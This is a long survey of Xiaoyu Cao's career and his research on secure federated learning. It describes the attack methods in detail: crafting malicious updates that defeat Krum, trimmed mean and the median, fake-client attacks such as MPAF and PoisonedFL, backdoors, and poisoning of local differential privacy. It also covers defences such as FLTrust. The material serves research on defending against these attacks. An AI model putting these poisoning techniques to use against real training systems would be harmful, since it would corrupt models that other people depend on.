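# Xiaoyu Cao's Career and Research on Secure Federated Learning

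## Career, collaborators and research problem

Xiaoyu Cao is a computer-security researcher whose papers, published between 2017 and 2023, concern attacks on machine learning and defences against them. The largest group of these papers is on federated learning, in which many devices or organisations train one model together, keeping their own data and sending only model changes to a central server. Google, for instance, trains the word suggestions of its phone keyboard this way. The server therefore has to build its model from contributions it cannot check. Cao has studied how much harm dishonest participants can do and how the server can limit it. He did nearly all of this research as a student of Neil Zhenqiang Gong, a security researcher now at Duke University, and had moved to Meta by October 2022.

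### Education and employment

*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) ends with short author biographies, and Cao's is the fullest account of his education. He received a bachelor's degree in engineering from the "department of gifted young" at the University of Science and Technology of China in 2016, a master's from Iowa State University in 2019 and a PhD from Duke in 2022. Jinyuan Jia, his most frequent co-author after Gong, lists the same three universities and years in his own biography. Gong received his first degree from the same Chinese university in 2010.

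Cao was working with Gong at Iowa State by April 2017, when Gong, Ozen and colleagues (2017) published *PIANO*. The paper describes a way for a voice-controlled device to recognise its owner by playing and detecting sounds to measure how far away the owner's phone or watch is. Cao was first author of another paper later that year.

*Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification* (2017), by Cao and Gong, addressed a different threat from the one Cao later studied. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a finished model rather than tampering with its training. For example, faint, carefully calculated noise can make the model classify a handwritten 0 as a 3. Cao and Gong took an image of a 0, made nine such altered versions, one for each wrong digit, and sampled 10,000 points from a small hypercube around each. The network still labelled most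 of those points 0, which meant that the altered images lay just across the boundary from the correct class. Cao and Gong therefore replaced the network's single prediction with a majority vote over the neighbourhood of the input, which they made as large as they could without losing accuracy on ordinary images.

The strongest targeted attacks of the time always succeeded on an unprotected network. The majority vote cut their success rate to under 20% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and under 7% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Cao and Gong also tested an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. An attacker who doubled the noise succeeded up to 64% of the time on MNIST. They still considered the defence effective, which is generous, though doubling the noise does make the tampering easier to see. FLCert used a majority vote again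 five years later, this time over whole models and with a proof.

Cao's adviser, Neil Gong, left Iowa State for Duke on July 1, 2019, according to his faculty profile at Duke University's Pratt School of Engineering. Cao received his master's degree the same year, so he very likely moved with Gong.

His dissertation at Duke, *Secure Federated Learning* (Cao, 2022), collects the main results. It opens with a general method for constructing attacks, which Cao used to break the defences then in use. It then presents FLTrust, a defence in which the server gathers its own small, clean dataset and weights each participant's contribution by how well it agrees with that data. FLTrust withstood the known attacks and an adaptive one, but Cao conceded that such experiments cannot guarantee anything about future attacks. He called the state of the field an arms race and argued that provably secure defences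 are one way to end it. The dissertation ends with one such defence, FLCert, whose guarantee covers every possible attack as long as the number of malicious participants stays below a limit.

The author note on the first page of *FLCert*, from October 2022, gives Cao's affiliation as Meta Platforms in Menlo Park, California. The alumni page of Gong's group at Duke University, in a copy from March 2026, also lists him as "Research Scientist at Meta". *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, October 2022) still gives his affiliation as Duke, presumably because he did the work there.

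The alumni page is weaker evidence of where Cao works today than its date suggests. Its entries give the year of the doctorate but no date for the job, so Cao's entry may simply record the post he took on leaving. The page does not always list a graduate's first job, though. Jia's entry places him at Pennsylvania State University, but his biography in *FLCert* says he started as a postdoctoral researcher in Illinois and moved to Penn State in July 2023. Gong either updates the page or lists the first permanent post. No later paper or patent from Meta under Cao's name has been found, so it is safe to say only that he joined Meta in 2022 and that his former adviser's page still listed him there in early 2026.

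### Publications and collaborators

Counting Cao's papers takes care because he shares his name with several other researchers. The *Xiaoyu Cao* page on dblp, the bibliography most computer scientists would consult first, is a disambiguation page that mixes several people's work. One of them plans electricity microgrids and has published far more recently than the security researcher. Others have written on maize fields seen from the air and on the grammar of a Chinese sentence pattern. The *Xiaoyu Cao* profile on Rankless is worse, because it has apparently merged two researchers' careers. It lists quantum information and cryptography as the author's leading subject, and the listed co-authors include Gong and Jia as well as a group of quantum researchers. Its citation totals are therefore useless for judging Cao's influence.

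The best way to distinguish this Cao from the others on dblp is to look for Gong as a coauthor. The page lists 19 published papers with Gong between 2017 and 2023, plus the dissertation and a couple of preprints. This method would miss anything Cao wrote without Gong, but no other security paper on the page appears to be his.

Seven of the 19 papers are about federated learning. The first, from 2020, is about attacks. FLTrust and an early version of FLCert followed in 2021. Four more appeared in 2022 and 2023: an attack that uses fake participants, a method for detecting malicious participants, FLCert itself, and FedRecover, which repairs a model after the server identifies the participants who corrupted it. Another six papers prove limits on what an attacker can do to other kinds of machine learning.

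Two more papers study dishonest participants in local differential privacy, a technique in which people add random noise to their data before handing it over. Of the remaining four, two came out in 2017 and two in 2021. Of the 2021 papers, IPGuard protects the owner of a neural network against theft by taking a "fingerprint" of the boundary between the network's classes, and *Understanding the Security of Deepfake Detection* studies how well detectors of faked images withstand attacks.

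Jia co-authored 14 of the 19 papers, including both on differential privacy and all six proofs outside federated learning. He is now an assistant professor at Penn State. Binghui Wang, now at the Illinois Institute of Technology, wrote four papers with Cao. All four are on certified robustness, which means proving that no attack up to a stated size can change a model's prediction. Two of them concern graphs, such as social networks, where the attacker adds or deletes connections.

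Minghong Fang, now at the University of Louisville, shares only two papers with Cao, but both are central. Fang is first author of the 2020 attack paper. *FLTrust* (Cao et al., 2020), the defence that followed, lists Cao and Fang as equal contributors, so it should not be credited to Cao alone. Zaixi Zhang, a doctoral student at the University of Science and Technology of China in 2022, worked on FLCert, FedRecover and the detection method. Gong's alumni page lists Zhang among visiting students and interns but gives no current post.

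### How a federated learning round works

Federated learning was already in commercial use when Cao began to study it. Besides Google's keyboard, the FLTrust paper cites the Chinese bank WeBank, which used federated learning to predict credit risk, and the MELLODDY project, in which more than ten drug companies trained models together for drug discovery. The appeal in each case is that participants do not have to share their raw data with one another or the server. Privacy law, particularly the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, made that more valuable.

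Each device or organisation that takes part is a client. The server maintains the shared model, or global model, which for present purposes is a long list of numbers $w$, its parameters. Training proceeds in rounds, and a round has three steps:

1. The server sends the current global model $w$ to all the clients, or to a selection of them.
2. Each client trains the model further on its own data and arrives at its own version, $w_i$. It sends back the difference, $g_i = w_i - w$. This is its local model update.
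3. The server combines the updates into a single one, $g$, by some formula, and changes the global model to $w + \alpha g$. The number $\alpha$, the learning rate, sets how big a step the model takes.

The formula in the last step is the aggregation rule, and it is where most of the argument about security takes place. Methods of federated learning differ essentially in which rule they use. The standard one is FedAvg, which Google developed, and it is a weighted average:

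$$g = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|D_i|}{N}\, g_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of clients, $|D_i|$ is the number of training examples that client $i$ holds, and $N$ is the total number of examples across all clients. A client with twice as much data gets twice the weight. This works well when every client is honest, and Cao and his co-authors used FedAvg without attackers as the accuracy standard that FLTrust had to match.

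With even one dishonest client it can fail completely. Suppose that a malicious client's share of the data is $p$, and that the weighted contributions of all the other clients add up to $h$. If the malicious client sends $x$, the average comes to $h + px$. The attacker can therefore pick any result $t$ at all and obtain it by sending

$$x = \frac{t - h}{p}$$

If 99 honest clients each send an update that raises a parameter by 1, an attacker with the same amount of data can lower it by 1 instead by sending −199. The sum is 99 − 199 = −100, and the average over the 100 clients is −1. Adding more honest clients does not help, because the attacker can send a larger negative number. Cao and colleagues stated the general result in the FLTrust paper and credited it to the earlier papers that introduced alternatives to the average.

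An attacker must know $h$ to move the model exactly to a chosen target, but it typically sees only the data and updates on the clients it controls. It can ruin the model without knowing $h$, because a large enough update in almost any direction will do so. Limiting the size of each update would stop this simple attack, but multiple malicious clients could still push the model in the same direction with updates that stay within the limit.

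### Poisoning attacks

An attacker can gain malicious clients by compromising genuine ones or by creating fake ones. Creating fake clients may require few resources. In the FLCert paper, Cao and colleagues gave the example of one powerful computer simulating many smartphones. The FLTrust and FedRecover papers assume that the server is honest and that malicious clients can send it anything.

Corrupting a model during training in this way is called a poisoning attack. The attacker can tamper with the training data on the malicious clients, for instance by switching the labels, and then let those clients train as normal. The attacker can also skip the training and write the local model update directly. This second method is more general, because the server receives only the update, and the attacker can send any update that tampered data would have produced. Cao's work on federated learning concentrates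 on the second method for that reason, and because it had been more damaging in earlier experiments.

Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack raises the model's errors in general. This is a kind of denial of service, because people will stop using the keyboard if its suggestions are mostly wrong. A targeted attack makes the model give chosen answers on chosen inputs and leaves its other answers unchanged. In an example from the FLCert paper, malicious clients relabel pictures of cars with a certain kind of stripe as birds, then scale up the resulting updates so that those from honest clients do not outweigh them. The finished model classifies cars with that stripe as birds and handles other pictures normally. Security researchers call a targeted attack a backdoor attack when the chosen inputs are any that contain a particular mark or pattern.

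A service provider that tests its model on ordinary examples will notice a successful untargeted attack, because accuracy drops. The same test can miss a backdoor, because the attacker designs it to leave accuracy on those examples unchanged.

Defences that work when one company holds all the training data do not transfer easily to federated learning. Many of them need to inspect the data, which the server in federated learning is not supposed to see. Others are proven to keep a prediction unchanged as long as the number of poisoned examples stays below some limit. As Cao and colleagues pointed out, a single malicious client can poison as many of its own examples as it likes. It can therefore exceed that limit, so a useful guarantee has to be based on the number of malicious clients instead.

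### Why honest clients disagree

The natural fix is to replace the average with a rule that ignores extreme values, such as taking the median of each parameter. Researchers call such rules Byzantine-robust, a term from distributed computing for systems designed to work even if some participants misbehave in arbitrary ways. The rules compare the updates with one another and discard or discount the outliers. They therefore depend on honest clients sending roughly similar updates, but honest clients often send dissimilar ones.

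Data is independent and identically distributed (IID) when every example is drawn separately from the same distribution. Federated data is often non-IID, meaning that its distribution differs from client to client. For example, a nurse and a football coach type different words into their phones, so further training on the nurse's messages changes a model differently than training on the coach's. Both clients are honest, but a rule that discards unusual updates may discard the nurse's, which would make the global model worse for everyone who writes like her.

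Differences among honest clients also make attacks harder to detect, because a malicious update can look no stranger than a genuine one from a client with unusual data. In lecture slides with the same main title as Cao's dissertation, *Secure Federated Learning*, Gong listed IID data among the assumptions behind the theoretical guarantees of Byzantine-robust rules.

Interpreting the experiments also requires knowing how the data is divided among clients. Researchers often split a standard dataset such as MNIST among simulated clients, which lets them choose how much the clients' data differs. Cao and colleagues did this with MNIST and CIFAR-10 in the FLCert experiments, but they also used recordings of human activity and, for next-word prediction, Reddit posts. In these last two datasets, each client corresponds to a real person.

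## Attacks by malicious clients

By 2018 researchers had proposed several Byzantine-robust aggregation rules and proved that they tolerate some malicious clients. Cao's first work on federated learning, with Minghong Fang as joint first author, showed how much damage an attacker could still do, mainly against three of these rules: Krum, trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median.

### Krum, trimmed mean and median

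Krum treats each local model update as a point in space, with one dimension per parameter. Suppose there are $n$ clients, of which at most $c$ are malicious. For each update, the server finds the $n - c - 2$ other updates closest to it and adds up the squared distances. The server then uses the update with the smallest total as the combined update and discards the rest. The reasoning is that even if the selected update comes from a malicious client, it has to lie close to many honest updates and so can't do much harm.

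The other two rules handle each parameter separately. For trimmed mean, the server sorts the clients' values for a parameter, drops at least the $c$ largest and $c$ smallest, and averages the rest. For the coordinate-wise median, it takes the middle value.

Dropping an extreme value does not cancel its effect, though. Suppose five clients send 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 for one parameter, and the server drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. The result is 0.3. If the last client is malicious and sends −0.1 instead of 0.5, the server drops −0.1 and 0.4, which is now the highest value. The average of the remaining values is 0.2. The median also falls from 0.3 to 0.2.

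The attacker gains nothing more by sending −1,000, so the rule limits the damage. How much damage remains possible depends on how much the honest clients disagree. If the other four had all sent values very close to 0.3, the result would hardly have moved. Non-IID data spreads the honest values out, and the attacker can do this for every parameter in every round.

### The 2020 attack framework

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, turned this weakness into a general method, which they presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2020. Cao's dissertation, *Secure Federated Learning*, calls the framework LMPA. In each round, the attacker chooses the updates of its $c$ malicious clients to solve

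$$\max_{g'_1, \dots, g'_c} \; s^{T}(g - g')$$

Here $g$ is the combined update that the server would compute without an attack, and $g'$ is the one it computes with the attack. The vector $s$ holds the signs of $g$: +1 for each parameter that would have risen and −1 for each that would have fallen. The expression therefore adds up how far the attack pushes each parameter back against the direction of training. (The paper states this in terms of whole models instead of updates, which is equivalent for these rules.)

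Fang and colleagues also tried ignoring the signs and pushing the model as far as possible in any direction. Against trimmed mean, on a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the error rate was then 10%, no worse than the 12% without an attack. Using the signs raised it to 52%. Undirected pushes probably cancel out from one round to the next.

The best attack on trimmed mean is the one in the example. When a parameter would rise, the malicious clients send values below every honest one, and when it would fall, they send values above every honest one. With 20 malicious clients out of 100, the server drops the 20 false values and the 20 honest values at the other end, then averages the remaining 60. Fang and colleagues kept the false values just outside the honest range so they would not stand out, and used the same attack on the median.

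Attacking Krum requires a different approach, because the attacker has to get its own update selected. One malicious client sends $-\lambda s$, which moves every parameter by the same amount $\lambda$ in the wrong direction, and the other 19 malicious clients send near copies of it. In this setting, Krum compares each update with its 78 nearest neighbours. The copies fill 19 of those places, so the false update has to be close to only 59 honest ones. The attacker starts with a large $\lambda$ and halves it until Krum would choose the false update.

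The attack described so far assumes that the attacker can see every client's update. Fang and colleagues regarded this "full knowledge" case as an upper bound on the threat. In the more realistic "partial knowledge" case, the attacker sees only the data and honest updates of the clients it controls. It uses the average of those updates to guess the signs, and their spread to guess the range of the honest values. On a neural network for MNIST with 100 clients, the guessed signs were right for 76% of the parameters.

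The experiments used 100 simulated clients, 20 of them malicious, with moderately non-IID data. The datasets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CH-MNIST (tissue images from patients with colorectal cancer) and a small set of breast cancer records. The table gives the neural networks' error rates in percent, in the order no attack / partial knowledge / full knowledge.

| Dataset | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
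|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11 / 75 / 77 | 6 / 14 / 23 | 6 / 28 / 32 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 16 / 90 / 91 | 10 / 26 / 28 | 9 / 21 / 29 |
| CH-MNIST | 29 / 73 / 81 | 17 / 69 / 69 | 17 / 57 / 63 |
| Breast cancer | 3 / 17 / 17 | 2 / 14 / 15 | 3 / 17 / 18 |

Fashion-MNIST has ten classes, so an error rate of 90% is no better than guessing. Krum did worst on the image datasets, probably because it copies a single client's update. Attackers with partial knowledge did nearly as much damage as those with full knowledge in most cases. Cruder attacks did much less damage. When the 20 clients trained on flipped labels, the MNIST error rate was 10% with Krum and 7% with trimmed mean.

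This is consistent with the proofs behind the rules. The proofs show how the error shrinks as the amount of data grows, for certain kinds of training objective, but they leave out constant factors, which can determine whether a model is useful.

The attack became effective only once more than 10–15% of clients were malicious. It also worked less well when the attacker guessed the wrong aggregation rule. Updates designed for Krum raised the error rate of trimmed mean only from 12% to 15%, and updates designed for trimmed mean had no effect on Krum.

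Fang and colleagues tried two defences that require the server to have a small validation set (100 examples in their experiments). For each client, the server computes the global model with and without that client's update. It then removes the $c$ updates that most increase either the error rate or the loss, a finer measure of prediction error. With trimmed mean, the loss test reduced the error rate from 23% to 12%, the same as without an attack. With Krum, it reduced the error rate only from 72% to 58%, and using both tests together still left it at 48%. Sometimes the tests removed honest updates and made things worse.

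The attack was still among the strongest on CIFAR-10 when Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared 15 attacks against 17 defences, using their own implementations. It cut accuracy from 71.2% to 50.5% on average across the defences. Only sending random noise cut accuracy further, to 50.3%, though the average includes defences that large random updates can easily overwhelm. When the data was non-IID and clients took a single training step per round, the 2020 attack was clearly the strongest on CIFAR-10, with accuracy at 29.1%. Every client took part in every round, however, so the benchmark measures how strong an attack is once the attacker has its clients, but not whether an attacker could get that many.

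### How many malicious clients are realistic?

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argued that nobody could control a large share of the clients in a real system. Two of the four authors worked at Google Research. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the clients would control 250 million phones. The attacker would have to buy or hijack the devices, evade anti-malware software and keep up with changes in the app, and anyone able to do that could make more money from bank fraud.

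Shejwalkar and colleagues estimated that attackers could realistically control at most 0.01% of clients if they write updates directly, and 0.1% if they only tamper with data. Earlier research on untargeted attacks had assumed 20–50%. It had also mostly simulated 50 to 100 clients that all take part in every round, which resembles a consortium of banks or hospitals more than a phone app. Shejwalkar's group considered direct manipulation of updates implausible in a consortium too, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their systems.

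At these shares of malicious clients, the best attacks reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point when the server used Byzantine-robust rules. The loss was also below one point when the server only limited the size of each update, which takes much less computation. Even plain averaging remained accurate, because the server picks only a few clients per round. In one experiment, it picked 50 of 34,000 clients in each of 500 rounds. An attacker with 0.01% of the clients would have three, and the server would pick one of them only about twice during training.

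"Highly robust" is too strong a description of the plain average, though. With 0.01% malicious clients, accuracy on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, fell from 85.4% to 76.4%. Shejwalkar and colleagues also used a lenient measure, the best accuracy the model reached in any round, so an attack that ruined the model in the last round would barely lower the reported accuracy.

### Fake clients

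In *MPAF*, Cao and Gong (2022) accepted that an attacker can't compromise a large share of genuine clients, which effectively conceded much of the case against the 2020 attack. They argued that an attacker can instead create fake clients, using free software that imitates Android phones.

The difficulty is that fake clients have no real training data, so the attacker can't estimate what honest clients will send. It knows only the global model that the server sends out. MPAF gets by with that. The attacker picks a bad model $w'$ with the same structure, for instance one with random parameters, and in every round each fake client sends

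$$g_i = \lambda (w' - w)$$

where $w$ is the current global model and $\lambda$ is a large number, a million by default. This drags the global model towards the bad one. Because the target never changes, the pushes from different rounds add up.

Cao and Gong simulated 1,000 genuine clients. When the server used FedAvg, adding 10 fake clients reduced the model to guessing, but so did sending random noise. Trimmed mean was harder to attack, but 100 fake clients still cut accuracy on Purchase by 32%, compared with at most 4% for the simpler attacks, and 250 fake clients cut it by 49%. Limiting the size of updates helped only partly. On Fashion-MNIST with trimmed mean, accuracy under attack was at most 68% at any limit, compared with 85% with no attack and no limit. A tighter limit weakened the attack but also restricted genuine clients' updates.

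MPAF answers the arguments about the cost of hijacking phones and about sampling. If a tenth of all clients are fake, so are about a tenth of those the server picks, and the attack worked about as well when the server picked 1% of clients per round as when it picked all of them. Cao and Gong also objected that security concerns the worst case. A single malicious client can wreck a model trained with FedAvg if the server picks it near the end of training.

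Cao and Gong added their fake clients to a simulation, so they did not test whether a real service would let them in. Shejwalkar and colleagues had explicitly assumed that services block fake accounts, and said that a provider with millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before using federated learning.

Faking a tenth of the clients in a large service that uses a robust rule is also daunting, since a tenth of a billion clients is 100 million imitation phones. The plain average is far more vulnerable. If the server picks 5,000 clients per round, the upper end of the range that Shejwalkar and colleagues give, an attacker needs only about 200,000 fakes among a billion clients to have one in a typical round.

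That matters because most platforms still use the plain average. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, surveyed nine industrial platforms and found that only IBM's and Alibaba's offered a Byzantine-robust rule. They nevertheless largely agreed with Shejwalkar and colleagues. They re-ran well-known attacks with randomly selected clients and devices of varying speed, and found that several lost much of their effect or became erratic. Many papers assume a fixed number of malicious clients in every round, which is a strong assumption when clients are selected at random. If the server picks 10 of 100 clients, the attacker must control about 70 of the 100 to be 99% sure of having at least four in a given round.

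A good identity check would stop MPAF. In experiments with health records for *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026), such a check rejected every update from a fake client, and the model scored 0.873, compared with 0.874 without an attack, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The check could not stop attacks by genuine clients. When the two clients with the most data flipped their labels and the server used FedAvg, the model scored 0.81, 0.22 and 0.20 in three runs. For a phone app, the threat therefore depends mainly on how well the provider can tell real phones from fake ones. In a consortium of ten, two dishonest members are enough to make up the 20% assumed in the 2020 attack.

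### Fake users in local differential privacy

Cao had already studied fake participants in a different setting. In local differential privacy, people add noise to their data before sending it, so the collector can estimate totals without knowing each person's true answer. Suppose that everyone answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 60% and lies otherwise. If nobody's true answer is yes, 40% of the reports will still be yes. If everybody's true answer is yes, 60% will be. To estimate the true share of yes answers, the collector subtracts 0.4 from the share of yes reports and divides by 0.2. A fake user who skips the noise and always reports yes contributes (1 − 0.4)/0.2 = 3, as much as three genuine users whose true answer is yes. Adding more noise improves privacy but also gives each fake user more influence.

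*Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (2019) shows that fake users can make items of the attacker's choice look popular in systems that estimate how common each item is or find the most common ones. It also tests three countermeasures, which worked in some scenarios and did little in others. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Key-Value Data* (2021) extends the attack to data such as product ratings, where the collector estimates both how many people rated a product and its average rating. The attacker then has to falsify two linked quantities at once.

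Liao, Lin and colleagues (2025) later found the same weakness in systems that estimate how many people fall within a range, such as an age bracket. In their attacks, described in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Range Query Protocols*, each malicious user had 5 to 10 times the influence of a normal one, partly because a routine step for cleaning up the estimates amplified the false data.

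## FLTrust and other defences tested by experiment

With Krum, trimmed mean and the median, the server compares clients only with one another, and any of them could be malicious. It can identify unusual updates this way but not harmful ones, and if most clients are malicious, the honest updates are the unusual ones. Cao and colleagues concluded that the server needs its own evidence. FLTrust, which they presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2021, gets that evidence from a small dataset that the service provider collects itself.

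### How FLTrust works

The provider first collects the root dataset, about 100 examples that it knows to be clean. This doesn't have to cost much. Cao and colleagues gave the example of Google, which had employees type on its keyboard to produce such data.

In every round, the server trains the current global model on the root dataset, just as a client trains it on its own data. The result is the server's own update, $g_0$. The server then handles the clients' updates in three steps:

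1. It gives each update $g_i$ a trust score, which is the cosine of the angle between $g_i$ and $g_0$. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The server replaces negative scores with 0.
2. It stretches or shrinks every update to the length of $g_0$.
3. It averages the rescaled updates, using the trust scores as weights.

In symbols, with $TS_i$ for the trust score:

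$$TS_i = \max\left(0, \frac{g_i \cdot g_0}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_0\|}\right), \qquad g = \frac{1}{\sum_j TS_j} \sum_i TS_i \, \frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\, g_i$$

Take a model with only two parameters, and let $g_0 = (1, 0)$. Three clients send updates, the last of them malicious:

| Client's update | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| (3, 4) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) |
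| (−10, 0) | 0 | (−1, 0) |

The weighted sum is 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.00, 0.96). Dividing by the total score of 1.4 gives about (0.71, 0.69). The plain average of the original updates is about (−2.07, 1.53), which moves the first parameter the wrong way.

Every update with a positive score points at least slightly in the direction of $g_0$, so their average does too. Malicious clients therefore can't make the model move against $g_0$ in any round, however many of them there are. They can still push it perpendicular to $g_0$, and a neural network has thousands or millions of perpendicular axes, compared with one in a two-parameter model. An update computed from 100 examples also only roughly indicates the right direction.

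### The original experiments

Cao and colleagues used six datasets: Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CH-MNIST, sensor recordings from the phones of 30 people, and two versions of MNIST that divided the digits among the clients differently. By default, 20% of the clients were malicious, all clients took part in every round, and the root dataset had the same distribution as the clients' combined data. Cao and colleagues gave the server the exact number of malicious clients when it used Krum or trimmed mean, which favoured those rules.

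The table gives percentages for CIFAR-10. The Trim attack is the 2020 attack on trimmed mean, and the last row shows how often a backdoor attack produced the attacker's chosen label.

| | FedAvg | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, no attack | 16 | 54 | 24 | 25 | 18 |
| Error, Trim attack | 81 | 51 | 72 | 75 | 20 |
| Error, adaptive attack on FLTrust | 90 | 58 | 69 | 82 | 20 |
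| Backdoor success | 100 | 7 | 96 | 96 | 2 |

Krum misclassified half the images even without an attack, which is the only reason the Trim attack appears not to harm it. The attack designed for Krum raised its error to 90%. Across all six datasets, no untargeted attack raised FLTrust's error more than four percentage points above FedAvg's error without an attack.

For the adaptive attack, Cao and colleagues put FLTrust's formula into the 2020 framework. The attacker knows everything, including $g_0$. Longer updates don't help because the server rescales them, so the attacker searches only for the most damaging directions. It starts from the Trim attack and adjusts the malicious updates one at a time, using small random changes to estimate how to turn each one. Like the original framework, the attack tries to do as much damage as possible in the current round and does not plan for later ones.

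Cao and colleagues also changed parts of FLTrust one at a time, using the non-IID version of MNIST. The full method had an error rate of 5–6%, with or without an attack. A model trained on the root dataset alone had an error rate of 21%, so including the clients' data greatly reduced the error. When the server kept the negative scores, the error was 28% without an attack and at least 90% under every attack. This can happen in the example above if a second malicious client also sends (−10, 0). The scores then add up to 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 − 1 = −0.6, and dividing by this negative total reverses the average, giving (−5, −1.6).

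Rescaling mattered mainly against the backdoor attack, which scales up its updates. Without rescaling, that attack raised the error to 94%, while the others left it at 8% or less. A version that only shrank the long updates had an error of 6% throughout, so stretching the short ones achieved almost nothing. In a version that also counted the server's own update in the average, with a score of 1, the adaptive attack raised the error to 94%. Cao and colleagues blamed this version's worse results on the small root dataset.

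FLTrust also withstood far more malicious clients than the other defences. On the same data, existing attacks had little effect even when 90% of the clients were malicious, whereas 40% pushed the error of trimmed mean and the median above 85%. For the adaptive attack, Cao and colleagues gave the tolerable share as 90% in one passage but only "over 40%" for the same dataset in another, so their summary figure of 40–60%, depending on the dataset, is safer to use.

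FLTrust's results depend heavily on how representative the root dataset is. Cao and colleagues tested this by drawing a growing share of the root dataset from a single class. With ten classes, a representative share is 10%. At 40%, FLTrust still worked well on most datasets, though the adaptive attack raised its CIFAR-10 error to 27%. At 60%, the same attack raised that error to 68%, and at 80% the model did no better than chance even without an attack.

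On Fashion-MNIST, with 60% of the root data from one class, FLTrust's error was 15% without an attack, not far above the usual 11%, but 90% under the attack designed for Krum. A provider with a skewed root dataset could therefore fail to notice the problem until it was attacked.

### The convergence theorem

Cao and colleagues also proved a bound on how far the global model can end up from the best possible one, $w^*$, for any number of malicious clients. After $t$ rounds, with high probability,

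$$\|w^t - w^*\| \le (1-\rho)^t\, \|w^0 - w^*\| + \frac{12\alpha\Delta_1}{\rho}$$

The first term is the starting distance, which shrinks every round if $1-\rho$ is between 0 and 1. The second is an error that remains no matter how many rounds are run. It contains the learning rate $\alpha$ and a quantity $\Delta_1$ that decreases with the size of the root dataset and increases with the number of parameters.

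The proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere and has a single lowest point. It also assumes that the root dataset and every client's data come from the same distribution. Most of the experiments break both assumptions because they train neural networks on non-IID data. Only the experiment on phone recordings trains a simpler model, logistic regression.

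The formula has a problem of its own. The theorem defines

$$\rho = 1 - \left(\sqrt{1 - \frac{\mu^2}{4L^2}} + 24\alpha\Delta_2 + 2\alpha L\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $L$ describe how sharply the loss curves and $\Delta_2$ is another sampling error. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, $\rho$ approaches a fixed positive number. The bound then has the model closing in on $w^*$ at a steady rate, although each of its steps has shrunk to almost nothing. So the theorem, as printed, cannot hold for very small learning rates. For larger ones, the terms containing $\alpha$ push $1-\rho$ above 1, and the bound grows every round. The case for FLTrust rests on the experiments.

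### Later attacks and benchmarks

Two of FLTrust's four authors later helped develop a stronger attack. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) argued that the malicious updates in earlier attacks cancel each other out across training rounds. On MNIST with trimmed mean, the 2020 attack's updates changed direction on more than 40% of the parameters from one round to the next late in training. Even with MPAF, which uses the same bad model as its target in every round, the updates changed direction on more than 35%.

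In their attack, PoisonedFL, the attacker chooses at random at the start whether to raise or lower each parameter and keeps to that choice until training ends. A random direction is enough because a large enough shift in it ruins a model. The attacker uses fake clients and sees only the global model. The attacker uses the model's last change to estimate how large honest updates are for each parameter, then gives the false updates similar proportions. The attacker also checks whether the model has moved in the chosen direction over the past 50 rounds more than chance would explain. If not, the server is probably filtering out the false updates, so the attacker makes them 30% smaller.

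Xie and colleagues simulated 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, and the server picked a tenth of the clients each round. The table shows FLTrust's error rate in percent. "Best earlier attack" is the most damaging of five earlier attacks in which the attacker could see every genuine client's updates.

| Dataset | No attack | MPAF | Best earlier attack | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 | 3 | 13 | 89 |
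| Fashion-MNIST | 17 | 17 | 21 | 88 |
| Purchase | 21 | 23 | 65 | 67 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35 | 34 | 47 | 89 |

Under PoisonedFL, the model trained with FLTrust did little better than random guessing on the three image datasets. FLTrust scores each round separately, so a small sideways push in each round can build up over hundreds of rounds. The other seven defences in the study also failed, though not always as badly. On Purchase, earlier attacks had already weakened FLTrust, at least when the attackers had full knowledge.

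*XFED* (2026), a later paper that introduces an attack whose malicious clients do not coordinate, reports very different results. In its experiments, PoisonedFL lowered FLTrust's accuracy by at most about seven percentage points in eight settings, and no other attack lowered it by more than about twelve. PoisonedFL was clearly working, since it cut FedAvg's accuracy from 75% to about 3% in one of those settings. The number of rounds and the quality of the root dataset might each explain part of the difference, the former because the attack needs time to build up. Whether FLTrust resists PoisonedFL is still an open question.

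FLTrust has held up very well against older attacks. In the 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, it had the highest average accuracy of 17 defences against eight attacks that manipulate updates directly, with 92.0% on MNIST and 72.0% on CIFAR-10. The runner-up scored 83.3% and 69.8%, and plain averaging of the updates scored 62.4% and 57.2%. FLTrust's lead was largest on non-IID data, where most of the other defences did badly. On MNIST, attacks that tamper with training data had an average success rate of 18.8% against FLTrust, the lowest for any defence. But the benchmark left out PoisonedFL, an attack that was already public, and gave the server root data with the same distribution as the clients' data.

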